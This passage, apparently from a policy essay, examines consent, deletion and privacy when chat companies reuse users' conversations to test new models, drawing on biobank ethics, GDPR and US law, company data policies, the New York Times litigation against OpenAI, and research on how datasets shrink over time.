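Dynamic consent is meant to solve this problem by keeping donors in contact with the biobank. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a system in which each donor has a personal page. There they can allow a wide range of studies, ask to decide case by case, or set different rules for different kinds of research, and they can change these choices at any time. Software attaches the choices to the data in machine-readable form, so another laboratory that receives the data also receives the limits on its use. A donor who dislikes one study can refuse it without leaving the biobank, so fewer donors may leave.

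Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg criticised earlier versions of this idea in 2013. They were concerned that frequent messages from a biobank could encourage the therapeutic misconception, in which people mistake research for care that will benefit them personally. They also worried that dynamic consent would leave individual donors to do the ethical review that a committee should do. The Uppsala University Ethics Blog (2013) made the practical objection more sharply, arguing that hundreds of thousands of people would have to follow planned research for the rest of their lives, while researchers could come and go as they pleased.

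Kaye and colleagues answer that dynamic consent doesn't have to replace broad consent, because a donor can choose broad consent on the page and ask for no further messages. Steinsbekk and colleagues thought that broad consent was still the better model but that biobanks should borrow some of the newer ways of communicating. That leaves the two sides disagreeing mostly about what a biobank may do with the samples of people who never look at the page.

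Those people may well be the majority. In an Australian genetic screening project, participants could set detailed preferences for future use of their samples and data. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (2026) reports that only 23.5% did so. They made most changes during the first session, but some up to three years later, and many people made changes in the week after receiving their results or learning that the project's website would close. This suggests that a reminder at the right moment matters more than an always-available settings page. These findings don't show that the other three-quarters were content, since some may not have noticed the questions or may have found them tedious.

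### What donors prefer

*Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) describes a survey in which a representative sample of about 1,600 Americans judged five policies for an imaginary biobank. The policy called "blanket consent" in the survey is broad consent in the sense used above, because a committee would review every project for its benefit to society and its protection of privacy.

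| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| One-time consent to any approved research | 44% | 38% |
| The same, with a warning that some studies may raise moral concerns | 28% | 4% |
| The same, with information about current studies and a right to withdraw | 29% | 6% |
| The same, except for kinds of research the donor has ruled out | 35% | 7% |
| Consent to each study separately | 43% | 45% |

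People disliked both extremes about equally. The warning gave donors no more control than plain one-time consent, but it made the policy much more acceptable. This suggests that many people wanted honesty about the uses more than a veto over them.

People can also agree to a policy without approving of it. About 68% of the respondents said they would donate under one-time consent, but a third of these willing donors still called the policy unacceptable. A chat company therefore can't infer from a high rate of agreement that its users think the arrangement is fair.

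Willingness to donate depended heavily on the purpose of the research. It fell from 68% to 55% if companies might use the samples to develop patents and earn profits, and to about 50% if the research might make abortion safer and more effective. Better security would not resolve these objections, because they are moral.

Other surveys give different answers, partly because they offer different choices. *A systematic literature review of individuals' perspectives on broad consent* (Garrison, Sathe and colleagues, 2016) covered 48 American studies and found that support for broad consent was strongest when it was the only option, when biobanks removed identifying details, and when they explained how they worked. According to its summary, people often preferred broad consent, but De Vries and colleagues quote its finding that only a minority favoured it when other options were available.

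Among 838 cancer patients in *Patients' Willingness to Provide Their Clinical Data for Research Purposes*, 58.6% accepted broad consent and 38.5% accepted specific consent. About half (50.2%) accepted use by default with a right to opt out, the arrangement closest to a chat company's. People who are ill may be unusually keen to help research on their own disease. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* describes a telephone survey of 751 people in Iowa, in which only 18% preferred an opt-out system for leftover hospital samples, while 67% wanted the biobank to ask first.

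Asking for narrower consent may not reduce participation much. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* reports a survey of 13,000 patients in which about two-thirds were willing to take part regardless of the type of consent or amount of data sharing. Black respondents and people with lower incomes, less education or less trust in researchers were more reluctant. Better forms alone are therefore unlikely to remove consent bias. All of these surveys asked about biobanks or medical records, and most of the questions were hypothetical, so they are at best a rough guide to what people would want for their chats.

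### Two disputes over stored blood

The Havasupai, a small Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, had unusually high rates of diabetes. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from about 200 members, who understood that it was for diabetes research. The consent form was broader and mentioned the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia. In 2003 a member of the tribe learned about this other research at a doctoral student's presentation. The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood.

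Nobody had been physically injured, and the form arguably covered some of the research. People objected because the studies could stigmatize the whole tribe and contradicted its account of its own origins, and because the researchers had talked to them about diabetes. A broad phrase on a form is weak evidence of consent if everything else about the encounter suggests a narrow purpose. Chat users are in much the same position when they open a chat to get help and a settings page mentions improving the service.

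Texas hospitals prick newborn babies' heels to test for serious diseases, and the state health department had kept the dried blood spots for research without asking the parents for consent. Five parents sued. Caulfield and Murdoch recount that the settlement required the department to destroy more than 5 million samples in 2010. The department had also given some samples to a military laboratory that was building a DNA database for identifying people, a use few parents would have expected for blood taken to test for childhood diseases.

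The Texas samples were useful for studying birth defects and childhood illness, so destroying them was a real loss. If the state had asked parents from the start, it would have lost some samples but probably kept most. A company that builds a failure set over several years without clear consent takes a similar risk, since one lawsuit could force it to discard the whole collection.

### What the law accepts

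Since 2019, the US Common Rule has included broad consent as a separate option for storing and reusing identifiable information. *Understanding Broad Consent* (Maloy and Bass, 2020) explains that researchers previously had to get consent for a specific study or ask an ethics board to waive it. The broad consent form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. An ethics board then only has to check that a new study is within the scope of the consent.

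Few institutions have had much reason to use this option. According to *Genomics, Big Data, and Broad Consent*, once a person has refused broad consent, a board can't waive consent for research on that person's identifiable information. The institution must therefore track every refusal. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* gives this burden as one reason for not offering the option, since researchers can still ask for a waiver or remove identifying details from the data. The rule rightly gives a refusal more weight than silence, but it also leaves an institution freer to use people's data if it never asks them than if it asks and they refuse.

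Under Recital 33 of Europe's GDPR, people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" that follow recognised ethical standards, because researchers often can't fully describe their purposes when they collect data. People should also be able to consent to only part of a project where possible. A recital guides the interpretation of the law but is not binding. GA4GH's *GDPR Brief* (2019), from an international alliance for sharing genomic data, describes broad consent as subject to continuing outside oversight, such as approval by an ethics committee.

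The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 wrote a similar rule into the law itself. People can consent to an area of scientific research if researchers can't fully identify the purposes at the time, the request meets recognised ethical standards, and people can agree to only part of the research as far as its purposes allow. The Act also says that commercial, privately funded work can count as scientific research, so a chat company's published study of replay might qualify. The case for routine release testing is weaker, for much the same reasons as under the EU's rules.

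### How a chat company differs from a biobank

Replay needs broad consent less than a biobank does. A biobank can't say what its researchers will study in twenty years, but a company can describe replay now: "We would like to use parts of your conversations to check whether new versions of this chatbot are safe. Software will do most of the checking, but staff may read some of the conversations." The company can't say which models it will test or which faults it will look for, but the activity stays the same. It is therefore asking for something closer to specific consent for a repeated use, and has little excuse for vague wording about improving services.

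Some later uses would go beyond that description, such as lending the conversations to an outside laboratory or testing an agent that can send data to other websites. *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems*, which applies broad consent to digital health data, requires that an ethics committee or similar body approve every new study and that participants remain free to withdraw. It also says that any change to the research should lead to a new request for consent. Sharing conversations with a new kind of recipient would be such a change for a chat company, but testing a new model hardly would.

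The argument for broad consent relies on an independent ethics committee to decide, on participants' behalf, which later uses are acceptable. Most chat companies have nothing like this for release tests, so users leave the choice to a company that wants to release its product. A company could set up a small panel with outside members, some of them ordinary users, to approve the general method once and any unusual use separately. Reviewing every test would be too slow if models change every few weeks. The panel would need the power to say no and should publish its decisions.

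People trust research less when companies benefit from it. Caulfield and Murdoch cite a 2012 survey of 1,201 people in Alberta, Canada, in which 45.1% had a great deal of trust in university-funded researchers. Only 19.5% had as much trust in university researchers with industry funding, and 6% in biobank research done by industry. Many biobanks work with drug companies, but their main purpose is usually research. A chat company tests its models partly to protect people and partly to sell a better product, and it should say so when it asks for consent.

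Conversations are also easier to read than blood samples, which reveal little until a laboratory analyses them. Anyone can understand a chat about an affair or a debt. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifiable information. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received. A biobank mainly has to prevent misuse and keep samples from being linked to names, but a chat company also has to limit ordinary reading by its own staff.

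The company has a stronger case than a biobank in one respect, because a blood donor may never benefit from the research, while someone who uses a chatbot every day may talk to the new model within weeks. If replay stops a harmful update, it may protect the people whose conversations revealed the problem. This is a good reason to ask them to take part, but it could also create a version of the therapeutic misconception. Someone who shares a conversation about self-harm "for safety" might think that a person will read it and help, when the company has removed their identity and will only use the text to test software.

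### What the current settings ask

King and colleagues examined 28 documents from six American companies, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They found that all six appeared to use people's chats for training by default. Business customers usually had the opposite default, so they got privacy that ordinary users had to ask for. The companies also spread the details over many documents, and the researchers had to read six of them to understand OpenAI's practices.

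Anthropic used to be an exception. In December 2024, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* reported that the company did not train on customers' chats by default. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would switch to an opt-out system. The company can change its policy, but people who accepted the earlier safeguards have not thereby accepted the new ones, because broad consent depends on the safeguards stated when it was given.

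The table compares the settings for personal accounts. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come mostly from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and the December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* The entries for Google and for all three companies' treatment of minors come from King and colleagues, so they may be out of date.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
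|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Chats may go into training | Chats may go into training | Chats may go into training |
| Stated purpose | Training models and improving their performance | Improving Claude | Improving products, services and machine-learning technologies |
| Effect of refusing | The company won't train on new conversations | The company won't use chats to improve Claude, apart from the exceptions below | Unclear |
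| Exceptions | Conversations the user rates | Conversations the user rates, or that the company flags for safety review | Chats that human reviewers have seen stay for three years by default |
| Minors | Accounts from age 13, probably with the adult default | Adults only, but with no age check | Trains on chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in |

Google's entry on refusal is unclear because King and colleagues contradict themselves. They write in the text that Google offers no clear way to opt out, but indicate in their summary table that it does.

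None of these descriptions mentions that the company may replay users' conversations to an unreleased model. Anthropic came closest in its 2025 notice, which said that people who shared their chats would "help us improve model safety", according to the news report *Anthropic users face a new choice*. But the notice went on to mention systems for detecting harmful content, which are different from tests of a new model's replies. "Improving performance" could include safety testing, but a reasonable person would more likely think of better answers.

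OpenAI appears to honour refusals in its replays, since Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people whose settings allowed model improvement. Anthropic always leaves out chats in Incognito, a private mode, when it improves Claude. But its exception for safety review allows it to use flagged conversations even if the user has refused, both to enforce its rules and to train the models its safety staff use. Flagged conversations probably include many of the most sensitive ones, and a user who has switched off the model improvement setting could easily think that the refusal covers them.

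### A complaint that becomes a test

Suppose a man tells a chatbot he is thinking of killing himself. The reply is cold, and he presses the thumbs-down button. Anthropic then stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separated from his user ID, and may use it for research and training. OpenAI also treats feedback as covering the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. The conversation could become part of a failure set and be used to test every new model for years.

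As a form of consent, feedback has some advantages over a general setting. The man chose to submit this one conversation, and both companies display a notice on the feedback form. He was also complaining about a bad reply, so using the conversation to prevent such replies fits his purpose better than almost any other reuse.

But he was in no state to study a notice, and he was rating one reply, not everything he had written before it. His click may also have overridden a refusal he made when he was calmer. The click seems a good enough reason to investigate the complaint, but a poor reason to keep the conversation as a permanent test.

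The company could ask him again a few weeks later, in plain words, before adding the conversation to a failure set. It would have to keep the conversation linked to his account until then, which carries a privacy risk. Many people would not answer, and those still in crisis might be the least likely to, so the failure set would lose some of its most important cases. The company could still use the complaint to learn what kind of reply went wrong and look for the same fault in conversations whose writers had clearly agreed.

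### The friend in the conversation

A donor's blood also contains information about relatives. If a woman inherited a rare gene variant from one parent, each of her full siblings has about a 50% chance of carrying it too. Biobanks generally accept her consent without asking her siblings, partly because the sample reveals only a probability about them and partly because she could hardly give blood if they all had to agree.

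A friend mentioned in a chat is much more exposed. If a user writes that "my friend Anna, who teaches at the village school, is drinking again", the log contains a definite statement about a recognisable person. The statement may also be false or unfair, since Anna had no chance to give her side. The company can't ask her permission without revealing what her friend wrote.

Under European law, this is Anna's personal data as well as the user's, and information about her drinking is health data. The user's explicit consent doesn't cover Anna. A company that relies on consent therefore needs another legal basis for using data about the people its users mention.

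The best practical answer is probably to disguise these people more thoroughly than the company disguises the user. Changing Anna's name, job and village would rarely affect whether the new model gives good advice about a friend who drinks. Where such details matter, the company could use the conversation once in a random sample and then delete the copy, instead of keeping it in a failure set that staff will read repeatedly. These steps wouldn't satisfy every legal objection, but they would greatly reduce the chance that Anna's pupils or employer learn what her friend wrote.

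### Teenagers

King and colleagues point out that children can't legally consent to the use of their chats for training. The same problem applies to testing. A chat company could ask a parent, as a biobank would, but a 15-year-old who has asked about sexuality or violence at home may have good reason not to want a parent asked. A company that accepts only adults still has some teenagers' conversations if it doesn't check ages.

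Excluding every conversation with a minor would protect minors' privacy but hide faults that affect them most, such as a model that flirts with children. A reasonable compromise might be to include teenagers' conversations in random-sample replay only if they have opted in, delete the copies soon afterwards, bar staff from reading them, and never add them to a failure set. The company would learn whether the graders flagged more replies to teenagers but could not check those flags by reading the replies.

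Biobanks that hold children's samples can ask for consent again when the children grow up. Caulfield and Murdoch note that electronic tools make this easier, and that some ethicists consider it necessary. A chat company could do the same for any conversation it still holds when the account's owner turns 18. An adult may feel differently about a conversation they had at 14, and a company that never asks would be relying on a click made when the person was too young to consent.

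### Yes to safety tests, no to training

Some people would let a company test a model on their conversations but not train one on them. The settings described above group both uses under improvement, so these people have to accept both or refuse both. Tiered consent would give them a separate switch for each.

Separate switches could also make the tests more accurate. Suppose that people who have opted out produce 20% of traffic, and that half of this traffic comes from people who would allow safety tests. The hidden share would fall to 10%. A new model that did better in the visible traffic could then be worse overall only if the rate of bad replies in the hidden traffic rose by more than nine times the visible improvement, instead of four times. The company could not assume that the bias had halved, because the people who still refused might differ more from the average user than the original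 group did.

The promise behind the second switch needs careful wording, because testing also influences training. Developers who see a model fail on a conversation will try to fix it, perhaps by inventing similar training examples, as Anthropic did after studying how people push back on relationship advice. The conversations also influence the product if the company chooses the version with the best test score. The company can honestly promise never to train on the person's words or a close paraphrase of them, but it can't promise that the conversation will have no effect on later models.

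It would also have to keep the two collections apart and let an outsider check that it does. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* notes that the number of options on a form influences what people choose, so more options are not always better. Two switches are few enough for most people to understand. Both should be off by default for conversations about health and other sensitive subjects, because European law generally requires explicit consent for these and a switch the user hasn't touched can't provide it.

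## Deletion and withdrawal from a test set

A regression test is useful because its cases stay the same. If the old model fails 80 cases and the new one fails 60 on the same test set, the difference must come from the models or from chance. If people can delete their conversations, the test set can change at any time for reasons unrelated to the models.

### What a person might want removed

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband hits her, gets a bad reply, and deletes the conversation a month later. By then the company may hold four things that came from her words:

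| What the company holds | What it reveals about her | What the test loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The stored conversation | Everything she wrote | Nothing, if the test has its own copy |
| The copy in a test set | Nearly everything except her name | One case |
| Later models' replies to it, with the grader's notes | Often a good deal, since advice on leaving a violent husband repeats her situation | The record of how each model handled her case |
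| Past scores that include it | Almost nothing | The comparison with earlier releases |

Most people who delete a conversation probably expect the copy in the test set to be deleted too. The model's replies and the grader's notes should be deleted with it, because they can reveal almost as much about the user as the user's own messages.

The company need not recalculate past scores when a user deletes her conversation. Nobody can learn anything about her from a failure rate of 8% on 1,000 cases, and recalculating it would alter the evidence on which the company approved a release. Reporting a new score after each deletion does carry a small risk. If the company reports 80 failures in 1,000 cases one day and 79 in 999 the next, anyone who knows that she deleted her conversation in between can work out that the model failed on it. Updating the score only after several deletions mostly avoids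 this.

Medical research treats finished work the same way. Our Future Health, a British health study, says in *How can I leave the programme?* that it destroys a person's samples and data after a full withdrawal, except what it must keep for purposes such as auditing, but can't remove them from research already done. The abstract of *The evolution of withdrawal* (2014) describes the right to leave a study "at any time" as limited in practice once biobanks are involved.

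### Erasure rights and their exceptions

Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to act. Whether it must agree depends on its legal ground for using the data. If it relied on consent, as it usually must for conversations about health, the person can withdraw that consent, and the company must erase the data unless it has another legal ground. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful, so the company can keep the scores from past tests.

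If the company relied on legitimate interests, the person can object. The company must then stop using the data and erase it unless it has compelling reasons that override the person's interests. Wanting to keep a thousand-case test set complete is very unlikely to qualify.

The duty to erase has an exception for scientific research, but only where erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Routine release testing may not count as research, and losing one conversation out of thousands rarely seriously impairs the testing. The exception would matter most if a conversation were the only known example of a dangerous fault, though even then the company could usually write a similar one.

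The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data, so nobody has a right to have it erased. A de-identified test copy is probably still personal data as long as the company can match it to the stored original. Deleting the original removes that link, which may make the remaining copy anonymous if nothing in the text points to the writer. A company could then use a user's deletion of a conversation as grounds for keeping the test copy.

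Thorough de-identification also makes deletion harder. If the company destroys every link between a copy and an account, it can't find the copy when the user asks for its deletion. The GDPR doesn't require companies to keep identifying details just to answer such requests.

The United States has no general federal right to delete, but about twenty states have privacy laws that include one. In California, people can ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them, and the business has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it needs more time. It may keep what it needs to repair errors in how an existing product works, or for internal uses the person would reasonably expect. It may keep data for scientific research only if the person has given informed consent and deletion would seriously impair the research. A company would have a weak case for calling replay error repair when the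 test concerns a model nobody has used yet.

Virginia's law is more permissive, letting companies keep data for internal research to develop, improve or repair their products, which seems broad enough to cover a failure set. Both states also exempt de-identified data if the company publicly commits not to re-identify it. A user in Virginia may therefore have much less control over the use of their conversations in a test set than a user in France.

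### How long companies keep conversations

When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from the account immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The company may keep it longer for legal or security reasons. OpenAI also deletes most API traffic after 30 days and never stores messages for business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement.

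OpenAI's help pages include an exception that lets the company keep a deleted chat if it has already de-identified it and separated it from the user's account. A copy in a test set would probably fit this exception. OpenAI's published terms don't make clear whether it removes such copies anyway.

Under its August 2025 policy, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows their use for model improvement, and otherwise for 30 days. If the user deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days and leaves it out of future training. It can keep conversations that users have rated for up to five years, conversations it has flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years, and its safety software's scores for those flagged conversations for up to seven years. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

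These exceptions for rated and flagged conversations cover the ones a failure set is most likely to contain. Users are most likely to rate bad replies, and safety filters are most likely to flag conversations about dangerous topics. A deletion button may therefore work poorly for the conversations people most want to erase, even if it works well for those about recipes and homework.

### The order to keep deleted chats

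A court can also order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot repeated their articles to users. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, declined to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. In May Wang noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without a court order. The *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where privacy laws required deletion.

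The order covered ordinary and Team accounts and most API traffic, but not the Enterprise and education versions. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately, allowed only a small legal and security team to open them, and ruled out any use except meeting its legal obligations. The deleted conversations therefore still existed but were not available for safety tests.

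The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI agreed to keep the deleted chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites that the news organisations had named.

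The two sides then fought over a sample of 20 million de-identified chats. On 5 January 2026, a judge upheld the orders for OpenAI to hand it over (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI calls the demand an invasion of users' privacy but confirms that it complied. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had destroyed billions of chats and kept deleting them after the May order. A lawyer for eight of the newspapers accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

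This is one side's account, and part of it looks overstated. The News Plaintiffs write that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the May order, but the agreement they had signed in October refers to separate data tables that OpenAI created in response to that order.

The motion also describes 78 million de-identified conversations that OpenAI already held and that the news organisations had tried to obtain. OpenAI answered that these were copies of chats from the same logs as the sample. Lawyers could demand a de-identified test set in the same way, so a company that keeps one for years should expect such a request.

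### Withdrawing from a biobank

Chat companies mostly offer a choice between keeping a conversation and deleting it. UK Biobank gives its participants three ways to leave:

| Choice | New information | Information and samples already given |
|---|---|---|
| No further contact | UK Biobank still collects it from health records | Researchers go on using them |
| No further access | UK Biobank stops collecting it | Researchers go on using them |
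| No further use | UK Biobank stops collecting it | UK Biobank destroys them |

Switching off model improvement in ChatGPT is closest to "no further access", because the setting applies to new conversations but not old ones. To end the use of an old conversation, the user has to delete it. Deletion is a greater loss for a chat user than for a biobank donor, who has no use for a frozen blood sample. A man who wants to keep a long conversation about his father's illness, but doesn't want anyone to test software on it, has no setting that allows this. A company could easily add one, and its users would then delete fewer conversations and perhaps trust it a little more.

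Carrying out a withdrawal is harder than recording it. UK Biobank used to send researchers their own copies of the data, so it had to rely on them to delete the data of anyone who withdrew. It now releases new data almost entirely through its own online platform and requires researchers to delete the older copies when their current projects end.

According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, removing withdrawn participants from a project on the platform was voluntary from October 2025, and enforcement was due to begin on 1 April 2026. Researchers get at least two weeks' notice before they lose access to shared files containing the withdrawn person's data. They regain access only after completing the update, which takes a day or two.

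A chat company could apply the same rule to its failure sets by not starting a test until the software has processed every outstanding deletion. Engineers who want to release a model would then have a strong reason to make deletion work.

A test set of user chats will probably shrink much faster than UK Biobank's dataset. UK Biobank describes its number of withdrawals as very small, but its participants volunteered for research and have to contact the biobank to leave. A chat user can delete a conversation in two clicks and may do so just to tidy a list.

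### What deletion does to a score

Suppose a failure set has 1,000 conversations and a model fails on 80 of them, or 8%. People then delete 100 of the conversations, including 40 on which the model failed. The same model now fails on 40 of the remaining 900, or 4.4%, so its failure rate has almost halved without any change to the model.

In general, if a model fails F of N cases, and people delete d cases of which it had failed f, the new score is

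(F − f) / (N − d)

The score stays the same only if the deleted cases failed at the same rate as the whole set. If people had deleted 100 cases at random, about 8 would have been failures, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. Losing 40 failures is far more than chance would produce. A company can run this check without keeping any deleted text, as long as it records how many of the deleted cases were failures.

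Rescoring both models on the 900 surviving cases removes the false improvement. Organisers of research competitions on Twitter data have long done something similar. They could distribute only tweet IDs, and competitors then found that 10 to 15% of the tweets had disappeared. The organisers usually scored everyone on the tweets that still existed at the end.

But rescoring can't show what happens in the missing cases. Suppose the 100 deleted conversations were mostly about violence at home, and the old model failed on 40 of them while the new model would have failed on 60. Failures on the full set would have risen from 80 to 100, but both models fail on 40 of the surviving cases, so the test shows no difference.

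The company can still calculate a range for the failure rate on the original test set. If the new model fails on 40 of the 900 surviving cases, its failure rate on the original 1,000 is between 4%, if it would have passed every deleted case, and 14%, if it would have failed them all. That range is too wide to justify approving a release, which is a good reason to find out which subjects the deleted cases covered and replace those cases.

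Replacing 100 deleted conversations with random ones from the logs would restore the size of the test set but fill the gap with easy cases. The company should look for replacements on the same subjects and of similar difficulty, then run both models on the whole revised set.

### How fast datasets shrink

The best measurements of this kind of loss come from social media. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2017) examined 30 collections totalling 147 million tweets about events such as elections, storms and terrorist attacks. The collections were gathered between 2012 and 2016. In May 2016 Zubiaga tried to download every tweet again and found 81.4%. The oldest collections had lost the most, up to 30% within four years.

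A test set that shrank steadily at that rate would lose about 8.5% of its remaining cases each year and half of its original cases in just under eight years. Some collections shrink faster. Zubiaga cites one that lost 27.3% of its tweets in six months.

The surviving tweets did not differ significantly from the originals in their words and hashtags, and their text closely resembled random samples of the same size. They did differ significantly in who posted them and when, so the losses were not random by every measure. Only 80% of the original authors still appeared, and Zubiaga suggests that many tweets disappeared because whole accounts did.

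This is only mildly reassuring for a safety test. Tweets about the same event are so repetitive that overall word counts would barely change if every tweet about one rare and painful subject disappeared. A failure set depends on such rare cases, and private conversations seldom duplicate each other. Some tweets also disappeared because Twitter suspended accounts, not because users chose to delete them.

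According to the News Plaintiffs in the New York litigation, OpenAI had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations selected for the sample, or 5%, because they were deleted before it could hand them over. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The replacements kept the sample at its intended size, but the plaintiffs argue that the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online. That argument clearly serves their case, and most of the supporting numbers are redacted in the public version of their motion.

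### Which chats people delete

There seems to be no published comparison of the chats people delete with the chats they keep. Whether they differ came up in court because the news organisations' case partly depended on it. OpenAI had argued that the deleted chats would add nothing to the billions it still had. In a second *Order*, dated 16 May (Wang, 2025), Judge Wang pointed out that this assumed no material difference between the two groups. Wang had earlier imagined a user who gets round the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. In the second order, Wang encouraged both sides to propose a way to find out whether deleted chats were different.

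Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. A permissible inference is a guess that a court may reasonably make, and this one wasn't based on measurements. People surely also delete chats because the chats are embarrassing, because someone else uses the same computer, or because they no longer need the answer. Deletions on Twitter have proved hard to predict from the tweets themselves. Most of the attempts that Zubiaga reviews scored only about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

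A company could measure the difference in deletion rates without keeping any deleted chats. It would grade a random sample of permitted conversations soon after people wrote them, then count how many of the flagged and unflagged ones had been deleted by their owners six months later. Suppose 50 in every 100,000 conversations had a bad reply, and people deleted 15% of those but only 5% of the rest. The rate among the surviving conversations would be about 45 per 100,000, so old logs would understate the original rate by roughly a tenth.

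An error of that size is tolerable in random-sample replay, which can use conversations that are only a few weeks old. It is worse for a failure set, which would lose 15% of its cases in half a year, and perhaps far more on the most sensitive subjects.

### Designs that honour deletion

For random-sample replay, the simplest solution is to let the sample expire. The company draws new conversations for each release, runs both models on them, and deletes the copies within 30 days. If someone deletes a conversation, any test copy will then be gone within about 30 days, even if the company has kept no record of whose conversations it copied. The test loses little accuracy this way, since Williams and colleagues suspect that the most recent conversations give better forecasts anyway. The drawback is that nobody can recheck old results. If a grader turns out to have been faulty, for example, the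 company can't regrade the conversations it used six months earlier.

A failure set can't expire so quickly, because it may take years to collect enough examples of a rare fault. The company needs an index to find and delete a user's data in every test set. It could label each case with a code calculated from the original conversation's ID and a secret key. When a user deletes a conversation, a program would recalculate the code and remove every case, reply and grader's note with that code.

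A thief who took the test set without the key couldn't trace the codes to accounts. The company still could, so the cases would remain personal data under European law. But without a link between cases and accounts, the company couldn't honour a user's request to remove their conversations. Removal through the index also misses any copy that an engineer has saved elsewhere or an outside laboratory has received. UK Biobank's experience suggests keeping the test set in one place and running the models there.

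The company could also keep only aggregate scores and delete every conversation after the test. This protects people best, but it rules out regression testing because developers can't run later models on the same conversations. Aggregates are still worth keeping alongside an index. If the records show that a failure set once had 120 cases on domestic violence and now has 30, developers know which part of the test has shrunk.

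### Rewriting a case before its source goes

A failure set could stay intact when users delete their conversations if the company replaced each real conversation with an invented one that provokes the same fault. A writer or a language model would change the person, the events and the wording, check that the old model still fails, and delete the original copy. If the rewritten cases work, which is a separate problem, the test can stay the same for years.

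The objection to keeping a deleted conversation with its details changed is that this follows the wording of the deletion request but defeats its purpose. The woman who deleted the conversation about her husband wanted it gone, and she would hardly feel that the company had listened if it kept a story about a wife in another town whose husband hits her in the same circumstances. She may also object to the company profiting from the abuse she described, and changing the names would not address that.

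European regulators have given some support to companies that anonymize personal data instead of deleting it. In 2018, Austria's data protection authority accepted that an insurer could satisfy an erasure request by irreversibly overwriting a person's name and contact details with invented ones. An insurance record contains little else about a person, but a conversation may still describe the user's marriage in detail after the name is removed.

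People have a strong claim over their own story but a much weaker one over the general lesson in it. If a company learns that its model replies coldly to people who mention violence late in a conversation about something else, it can't reasonably be expected to forget this when one of them deletes a chat, just as a doctor doesn't unlearn what a case taught them when the patient changes practice. A test case that contains only the lesson seems acceptable, but one that the user or their family would recognise is still the user's conversation.

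The company should rewrite a case when it first adds it to the failure set, while it still has permission, and tell users in advance that it does this. If it waits until the deletion request arrives, it makes a new use of the conversation just after the owner has asked it to stop. If the model fails only when the case includes details that would let the woman recognize it as hers, the company should drop the case when she deletes the conversation.

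## Public, donated and synthetic conversations as substitutes

A company could avoid most disputes over consent and deletion by testing its models on conversations that people have agreed to publish or donate, or on synthetic ones. But it would lose some evidence about how people use the models. OpenAI has measured that loss for WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations.

### Who wrote WildChat

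Between April 2023 and May 2024, researchers offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share models and data. In return, users explicitly agreed to let the researchers collect and publish their de-identified conversations. *WildChat* (2024) describes the resulting collection of one million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. The conversations are short, averaging about 2.5 exchanges each.

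WildChat users were not typical chatbot users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later version of WildChat with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Even occasional WildChat users behaved more like Copilot's heaviest users than like its occasional ones. The gap is large, although Copilot is an imperfect comparison because many people used it as a search engine.

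WildChat is also old. The later version runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson found that its last year contains huge batches of nearly identical prompts, such as requests to translate a text or list the names in it. Programs were evidently using the free service, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything from September 2024 onwards. A newer public collection is not necessarily a better sample of how people talk to chatbots.

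### How well it predicted real use

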